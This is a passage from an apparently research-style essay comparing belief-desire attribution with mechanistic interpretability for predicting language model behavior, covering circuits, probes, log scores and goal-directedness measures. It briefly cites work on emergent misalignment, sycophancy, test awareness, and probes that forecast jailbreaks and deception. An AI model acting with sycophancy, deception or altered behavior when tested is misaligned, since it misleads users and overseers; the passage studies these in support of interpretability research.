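| Wrong labels in the prompt | Reconstructed | Halawi and colleagues explained the errors afterwards, but chose heads before testing them on other datasets | Intact, then altered |
| Discarded first tokens | Reconstructed | Xiao and colleagues explained the failure afterwards; their forecast about a sink token was reported with the result | Altered memory; new models for the sink token |
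| One word repeated | Reconstructed | Yona and colleagues explained the failure afterwards; their forecast about non-identical sequences was reported with the result | Intact |
| Rhyming couplets | Reconstructed | Lindsey and colleagues guessed wrongly without a circuit, then found the circuit | Intact, then altered |
| Emergent misalignment | No published forecast known; Marks and colleagues' theory came afterwards | Wang and colleagues' feature sometimes gave a warning before the test questions did | Altered |
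| Sycophancy | Reconstructed | Researchers located a feature for a behavior they already knew | Intact, then altered |
| Ordinary requests | Users make them in advance but seldom record them | None | Intact |
| Linked decisions about one case | Smolin and Wilder, tested on new cases | None | Intact |
| Moves on a grid | Okcu and colleagues, tested in new situations | The same forecast, since it used activations | Intact |
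| Refusal after steering | Reconstructed | Joad and colleagues set the strength after seeing replies | Altered |
| Test awareness | Reconstructed | None for the direction of the effect | Altered |

Ten of the fifteen belief-desire forecasts were reconstructed afterwards. In these cases, saying that belief-desire attribution "missed" usually means that it would have missed if someone had used it. For example, Rumbelow and Watkins weren't comparing the two methods, nor were Xiao and colleagues, and neither team recorded in advance what a person who treated the model as an agent would expect.

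The closest thing to a record of forecasts is the survey in which researchers rated emergent misalignment as surprising, though they rated results instead of forecasting them. Vafa and colleagues recorded people's expectations before showing them a model's answers, but asked only whether the answers would be correct.

Forecasts reconstructed after the result is known are more reliable in some cases than in others. Almost anyone would have expected ChatGPT to repeat a short string, so for glitch tokens a reconstructed failed forecast is nearly as good evidence as one made in advance. For the prompts with wrong labels, someone who has seen the result can make the method look good or bad by choosing which desire to attribute to the model.

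Mechanistic forecasting also has gaps, since nobody is known to have used a mechanism to predict the first glitch-token failures, the first failures to repeat a word or the first case of emergent misalignment. Most of the credit for mechanistic forecasting comes from work researchers did after these behaviors were discovered.

### Adding a belief after a failure

Chemists once held that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this as an example of a theory fudged to fit the data.

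Explanations that attribute beliefs and desires can also be fitted to a result afterwards. Suppose a model either accepts or refuses each of ten requests, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible patterns of response. If a forecaster may add a separate belief or desire for every request, such as "it thinks this one is a trick", they can explain all 1,024 patterns, so explaining the one that occurred is no achievement. A forecaster who attributes one desire, and says beforehand which requests it covers, can explain only one pattern.

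It is still reasonable to revise an attributed belief after a failed prediction. The philosopher John Worrall gives a comparable example from physics. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists calculate it from the bands of light and dark in one experiment. Those bands give no support to the wave theory, because the physicists used them to fill in the missing number. But they can then use the theory and that number to predict the result of a different experiment.

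A forecaster can test an attributed belief in the same way. If a chatbot gives an outdated command and we infer that it thinks the user has an old version of some software, that answer doesn't confirm the inference. We can test the inference by asking the chatbot which menus the user should see and checking whether it describes the old version's menus. The beliefs that Smolin and Wilder inferred passed tests of this kind.

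### Many circuits for one behavior

A circuit might seem harder to adjust than a belief, because researchers can point to its parts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's behavior and internal activity determine a single mechanistic explanation. They used networks small enough that they could list every candidate circuit.

One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately for "first is 1, second is 0" and "first is 0, second is 1" and combining the answers.

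Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could compute XOR by themselves, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logical steps, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit. They also started from two candidate procedures and looked for units that responded to interventions exactly as the steps of each procedure should. They found 159 perfect mappings in total, with at least one for each procedure. Together the two approaches produced 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

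As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Every network that yielded a circuit interpretation yielded more than one. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn up to four functions at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. A language model learns far more than four tasks, so these toy networks could overstate how many explanations would fit it.

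Studies of language models suggest that different circuits can account for the same behavior, but that this may be a less serious problem for forecasting. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that circuits with few parts in common can reproduce the same behavior almost exactly. The proof relies on there being so many possible circuits that some different sets of parts are bound to add up to nearly the same output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports several circuits for the same behavior in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but finds that they compute identical functions, so a forecaster could use any of them.

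*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of the neurons that a typical demonstration would report. It finds that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. This is a problem for forecasters, who most need help when the model is unsure.

The level of detail at which a circuit is described also affects forecasts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits in five models. Circuits made of large components, such as whole multilayer perceptrons, were similar across examples but also across different tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples. A forecast based on large components may therefore be too general to distinguish one task from another, while one based on neurons may not apply to the next prompt.

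Suppose one researcher concludes that an attention head copies the last word of a sentence, and another concludes that it copies the word before a comma. If the only comma in every sentence they tested came right after the last word, both explanations fit all the results. But they lead to different forecasts for a sentence with a comma in the middle. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation need not be unique if it is useful for prediction and control. Anyone who takes this view has to test the explanation on inputs where rival explanations lead to different predictions.

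### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some positive results were likely to appear by chance.

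*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar demonstration with a copy of BERT, an older language model, that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Still, an analysis of 300 sentences from film reviews found activity that correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe classified the reviews better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. It is less likely to remove the probe's result, because even a random network passes along information about the words it receives. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network and checking how much better the trained network does.

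It also cites studies in which sparse autoencoders found features that looked meaningful in random transformers. These findings are a reason to be cautious about features with persuasive labels, but not to dismiss every feature. For example, Vetter and colleagues' persona features had far stronger effects than random ones, which a persuasive label alone wouldn't explain.

Researchers can also misread trained networks. Ma and Rui's probes found a rhyme at the line break in Llama 3.1 70B, but the model hardly used it. Heidari and colleagues' direction for test awareness barely predicted which replies would show that awareness.

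### Friedman and Duede's objection

Some researchers try to combine the two methods by looking inside a model for states that act as beliefs, desires or intentions. The philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that this approach is too fragile to show whether a model has such states or to predict what it will do. They think researchers should start by studying behavior in many different settings.

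Believing something is different from merely accepting it. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that a client is innocent without believing it. Both states can guide action and fit with the lawyer's other assumptions, but a belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across situations, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones could be detecting either state. It may not even be detecting truth, since sorting statements by whether experts widely believe them would give mostly the same labels.

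The same difficulty arises with rhyme planning. The philosopher Williams doubts that a model's planned word amounts to an intention, because an alternative rhyme still influences the line, whereas a person with an intention is supposed to be committed to it. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a backup plan and choose their first steps so that they can still switch to it. The evidence from inside the model fits both a planner with a backup and a system that never committed to anything.

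One proposal is to run severe tests, in Mayo's sense, in which researchers vary the prompt, the earlier conversation, the available tools and the training. In one example, Geng and colleagues asked models for their opinion on an issue such as banning single-use plastics and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. Both the stated opinions and the choices shifted after the models debated the issue or read about it. Anyone could use this result to forecast behavior in long conversations without examining the model's internals.

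The best answer to Friedman and Duede is that behavior doesn't determine a unique explanation either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about methods that study only inputs and outputs, though not in reply to them. Ma and Rui, for example, had to replace hidden states to tell apart two Gemma models that rhyme about equally well. That intervention was itself a severe test, since the larger model would probably have kept its original rhyme if it hadn't been using the information at the line break.

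The objection is also weak against forecasts that don't mention beliefs. Land and Bartolo's list of under-trained tokens can be right or wrong whether or not a token's embedding counts as a mental state. Friedman and Duede accept that mechanistic work is worth pursuing, and they admit that behavior in one setting may not carry over to another.

Their argument does apply when someone finds a feature, calls it a belief and then predicts that the model will do everything a believer would do. Suppose researchers find a feature that is active when a model says a bridge is safe. Before calling it a belief, they could give the model new evidence of a crack and, in a separate test, make the consequences of being wrong worse without changing the evidence. If the feature represents a belief, it should weaken after the new evidence but stay about the same when only the consequences change. The model's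 answers about whether the bridge is safe should follow the same pattern, even if the worse consequences make it more reluctant to send a truck across.

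## Scoring both kinds of prediction on the same outcomes

We can compare two forecasters directly only if both give a probability for the same event. Suppose one predicts that the message to Inês will decline politely, and the other predicts that it will begin with "Oi". Even if both are right, we can't tell which of them knew more. We could compare them if both instead estimated the probability that the message mentions money.

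The logarithmic score compares such estimates, using the same loss that researchers use for a model's next-token predictions. If $p_i$ is the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened on request $i$, the forecaster's total loss over $n$ requests is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

The log score is measured in nats, and lower is better. A forecaster who gave 90% to what happened loses 0.11 nats, while one who gave it 1% loses 4.61. Overstating confidence increases the loss on average. Someone who thinks a request has a 97% chance of success expects to lose 0.13 nats by reporting 97% and 0.21 by reporting 99.9%.

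### An invented test with 100 requests

Suppose users send a chatbot 100 simple requests. It carries out the 98 ordinary ones but fails on the other two, which contain glitch tokens.

A mental-state forecaster assumes that the chatbot understands each request and wants to help. Allowing for occasional mistakes, they give success a probability of 97% every time, and lose

$$98 \times 0.0305 + 2 \times 3.507 \approx 10.0$$

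A mechanistic forecaster has a list of the under-trained tokens but knows nothing else about the chatbot. They give failure a probability of 95% on the two requests with glitch tokens and 50% on all the others, and lose

$$98 \times 0.693 + 2 \times 0.051 \approx 68.0$$

Someone who used the mechanistic forecast for the two requests with glitch tokens and the mental-state forecast for the rest would lose only about 3.1. They could decide beforehand which forecast to use for each request by checking the list of tokens.

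The ranking depends on how many of the 100 requests contain glitch tokens:

| Requests with glitch tokens | Mental-state forecaster | Mechanistic forecaster | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | 68.0 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 37.8 | 62.9 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 3.4 |
| 17 | 62.1 | 58.4 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 176.9 | 37.2 | 4.1 |

The choice of prompts can therefore determine which forecaster scores better, even though neither has learned anything new. Everyday requests would favor the mental-state forecaster, and a sample drawn from a list of suspect tokens would favor the mechanistic one.

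The mental-state forecaster's loss of 10.0 is also slightly worse than the 9.8 that someone would lose by predicting 98% every time, knowing only that 98% of requests succeed. To show that attributing beliefs and desires helps, a forecaster has to give different probabilities to different requests and lose less than 9.8. The mechanistic forecaster's 50% is artificial too, since anyone who knows about tokenizers also knows that chatbots usually manage simple requests. A forecaster who used both pieces of knowledge would match the combined score without attributing any beliefs.

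### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. It describes a system either as an agent, which pursues some goal, or as a device, which follows a rule linking its inputs to its actions. Some systems fit both descriptions equally well. For example, we can describe a thermostat as wanting the room to be near the set temperature or as following the rule "if it's too cold, start heating", and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

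Let $x$ be the inputs a system received and $y$ the actions it took. If we start out thinking that the two kinds of description are equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed actions, averaged over the goals considered. $M_d$ is the corresponding average over the devices. The logarithmic score is closely related, because $-\log M_g$ or $-\log M_d$ is the total loss of a forecaster who predicts each action from the ones before it.

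Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and usually takes a best move toward it. In the device descriptions, its next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it. The table gives the loss for each.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
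|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 nats gave odds of about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it moved randomly, the formula gave a 92% probability that it was a device. But both descriptions did worse on the random moves than guessing evenly among the four directions, which would have lost only 138.6 nats. The formula only compares the two descriptions with each other, so we need a separate baseline to know whether either did well.

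In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. With a single fixed goal, the agent description had a loss of 92.1 nats, compared with 64.5 for the device description. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent change its goal, the loss fell to 30.3. Allowing goal changes resembles adding a new desire after every failed prediction, except that here the score penalizes the extra freedom. A description that allows a switch at any step spreads its probability over many more paths, so it lowers the total loss only if the switch explains a lot.

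If the formula were applied to a language model, it would compare goals with rules fitted to the model's outputs. It wouldn't test a mechanistic forecast, because it infers devices from behavior without examining the weights. Orseau and colleagues also leave out the design stance, which is often the closest competitor to belief-desire attribution on ordinary requests.

The answer would depend heavily on which devices we allow and how much we penalize long descriptions. A complete list of a model's weights counts as a device, and it predicts the model's replies as well as anything can. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that halves a device's probability for every extra bit of description. For 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, the penalty is about 89 billion nats. If an agent description had a log loss one nat per token higher than the weights, it would take about 89 billion tokens of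 text for the weights to make up the penalty. On any realistic amount of text, the agent description would score better because it is short, even if it predicted badly.

### How much a goal improves prediction

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. They start from Dennett's view that attributing a mental state is justified when it helps prediction. Smith and colleagues similarly define a system as having a belief to the extent that we can predict its behavior by modeling it as an agent with that belief.

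A utility function gives each outcome a number that says how good it is. For a single decision among $k$ options, let $u(s,a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ in situation $s$. An agent with this utility function takes each action with probability

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta u(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta u(s,a')}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how reliably it picks the better options. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement over random guessing at the value of $\beta$ that predicts best:

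$$\text{MEG}_u = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\bigr] - \ln\frac{1}{k}$$

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can run left or right, with cheese on one side. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth -1. If the mouse runs toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best $\beta$ is about 0.69, and the average log probability of its moves is -0.50. Random guessing gives -0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does a mouse that always runs the other way, because $\beta$ can be negative.

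If we don't know the goal, we can search a set of utility functions for the one that predicts best. If the set is too large, we learn little from the search, because for any reply a chatbot writes, some utility function rewards exactly that reply. We could likewise explain a lectern's position by saying that it wants to be there. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text wouldn't be very insightful. The utility function has to concern an effect of the text, such as whether a user's program passes its tests.

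Even then, a low score might only mean that the task was easy. MacDermott and colleagues computed the measure for a small grid with a cliff along one edge, then enlarged the goal from one square to four. The best route's score for reaching the goal fell because more routes succeeded, which made success weaker evidence of aiming for the goal. A high score is also ambiguous, because an agent pursuing a distant result can look just as committed to the steps along the way. The score also applies only to the situations tested, and two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one early choice leads them to different parts of the grid.

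The main limitation for comparing methods is that the baseline is random guessing. A high score shows that a goal predicts behavior better than chance, but not whether a mechanism would have predicted it better still. Replacing $\ln\frac{1}{k}$ with the log probability from a mechanistic forecast would compare the two methods directly. MacDermott and colleagues think mechanistic methods might be better at finding a system's goals and predicting how it will act in new situations, though in 2024 they judged behavioral methods more practical.

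Nobody appears to have applied either formula to ordinary chatbot conversations. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their formula only in small grid worlds, and tries a related method in more complex environments. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) studies models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, but instead of applying either formula, it measures how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a given goal. It finds that most models do not use them fully.

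*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared gpt-oss-20b's moves on a grid with the optimal moves. When the grid contained a key but no door to open, 97.2% of the model's moves were still optimal, so a forecaster who attributed only a desire to reach the goal would have done well. But the model picked up the useless key in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When there were two equally short routes to the goal, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. A forecaster who also attributed a mild desire for keys would have predicted these moves better, and could have tested that attribution on new grids.

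### Probes against readers of the text

Researchers have begun to compare forecasts from a model's activations with forecasts from its text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b as the models reasoned about multiple-choice questions. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through the reasoning. They also gave the reasoning so far to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which answer, if any, the first model had settled on.

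On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the probes could predict the final answer from the start, while Gemini could predict it only much later. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the two methods' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but by only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For gpt-oss-120b, they differed by 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

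However, Gemini wasn't predicting from beliefs and desires. Boppana and colleagues let it reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet point to an answer, to discourage it from working out the answer itself. Someone following Dennett would work out the answer, assume that DeepSeek-R1 knows it too, and predict that the model will choose the correct option. On easy factual questions, this would probably succeed before the model had written anything.

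In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) asked forecasters to predict what a model would do if it were run again. Each forecaster saw a question and OLMo-3-7B-Think's reasoning and answer. In one task, they predicted how often the model would repeat that answer, and in the other, how much removing each part of the question would change it. For example, a sentence scored 0.6 if the model gave the same answer in all ten runs with the sentence and in four of ten without it.

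They trained a copy of OLMo to make these forecasts and compared it with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which received no training on the task. They also trained a small predictor on the hidden states of an unchanged OLMo and a network with OLMo's architecture but random starting weights. The table shows how well each forecaster ranked the cases, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. The last two rows come from a separate comparison on a similar test set.

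| Forecaster | Repeating the answer | Removing part of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of OLMo | 0.571 | 0.731 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.308 | 0.690 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.305 | 0.672 |
| Predictor on OLMo's hidden states | 0.475 | 0.245 |
| Network with random starting weights | 0.477 | 0.534 |

The trained copy did best on both tasks, but this doesn't clearly show that mechanisms predict behavior better than attributed beliefs and desires. Levy and colleagues didn't identify any component of OLMo or work out what it does. On repeated answers, even the network that began with random weights did better than both readers, so much of the trained copy's lead probably came from training on thousands of examples with known outcomes. The predictor that used the hidden states, which comes closest to a forecast from the model's internals, did better than the readers on one task and much worse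 on the other.

In another test, the forecasters predicted whether a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.768. A copy of OLMo trained directly on this task scored 0.732, and a copy first trained on removing parts of the question scored 0.800.

GPT-5.4 and Claude may have reasoned about what OLMo believed, but Levy and colleagues didn't prompt them to. The prompts describe the task neutrally, for example as estimating how stable an answer is.

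A text reader can also be trained. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) predicted whether a small model would answer logic puzzles correctly from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before it had stated an answer. A probe on the model's hidden states achieved a concordance of 0.758. DeBERTa, a language model Kirin trained to make the same prediction from the text, achieved 0.770, and a second trained reader achieved only 0.552. The gap between the probe and DeBERTa was well within the margin of error. But when Kirin scored the model's first answer instead of its last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe rose to 0.777.

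Both kinds of forecaster might simply have recognized which puzzles were hard. On 1,164 new puzzles, the probe alone scored 0.683, and a forecast from the model's confidence and a few facts about each puzzle scored 0.681. Kirin therefore also compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, which holds the difficulty fixed. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, and DeBERTa did so in about 72%. DeBERTa learned a statistical pattern in the text, so we can't infer from its success how well someone attributing beliefs would have done.

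Probes can also forecast behavior from the prompt alone. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports probes that predict whether a model will refuse, fall for a jailbreak or ignore a required format, though they work less well for long outputs. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) predicts the activations a model will have during its answer, then uses those activations to predict behaviors such as deception.

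However, according to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), a probe can succeed without revealing a mechanism in the model. This doesn't affect the score, because a correct forecast counts however the forecaster arrived at it. But it does affect whether we can credit the forecast to an understanding of the model's parts, as we can with Land and Bartolo's ranking of tokens.

### What a direct contest would need

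No published study appears to have used the same prompts to score both a forecaster who reasons from beliefs and desires and one who reasons from a known mechanism. Smolin and Wilder, for example, did not compare their belief-based forecasts with mechanistic ones.

In a contest between the two kinds of prediction, the belief-desire forecaster would write down the beliefs and desires they attribute to the model before giving a probability. The mechanistic forecaster could inspect the weights and use any circuit researchers had already found, but couldn't run the model on the test prompts. Tracing a new circuit takes a lot of effort, so the organizers would also have to limit time or computation.

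Both forecasters should see the same number of earlier prompts with known outcomes. Otherwise extra examples could determine which one does better, as they may have for Levy and colleagues. The comparison should also include two simple baselines, one that always predicts the average success rate and one that predicts that the model will do what its developer trained it to do. If the belief-desire forecaster can't beat the second baseline, attributing mental states to the model hasn't improved the prediction.

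The organizers should publish the losses for each type of prompt as well as the total. In the hypothetical test with 16 glitch tokens, the two forecasters' totals differ by less than half a nat, even though one knew only about the glitch tokens and the other knew nothing about them.
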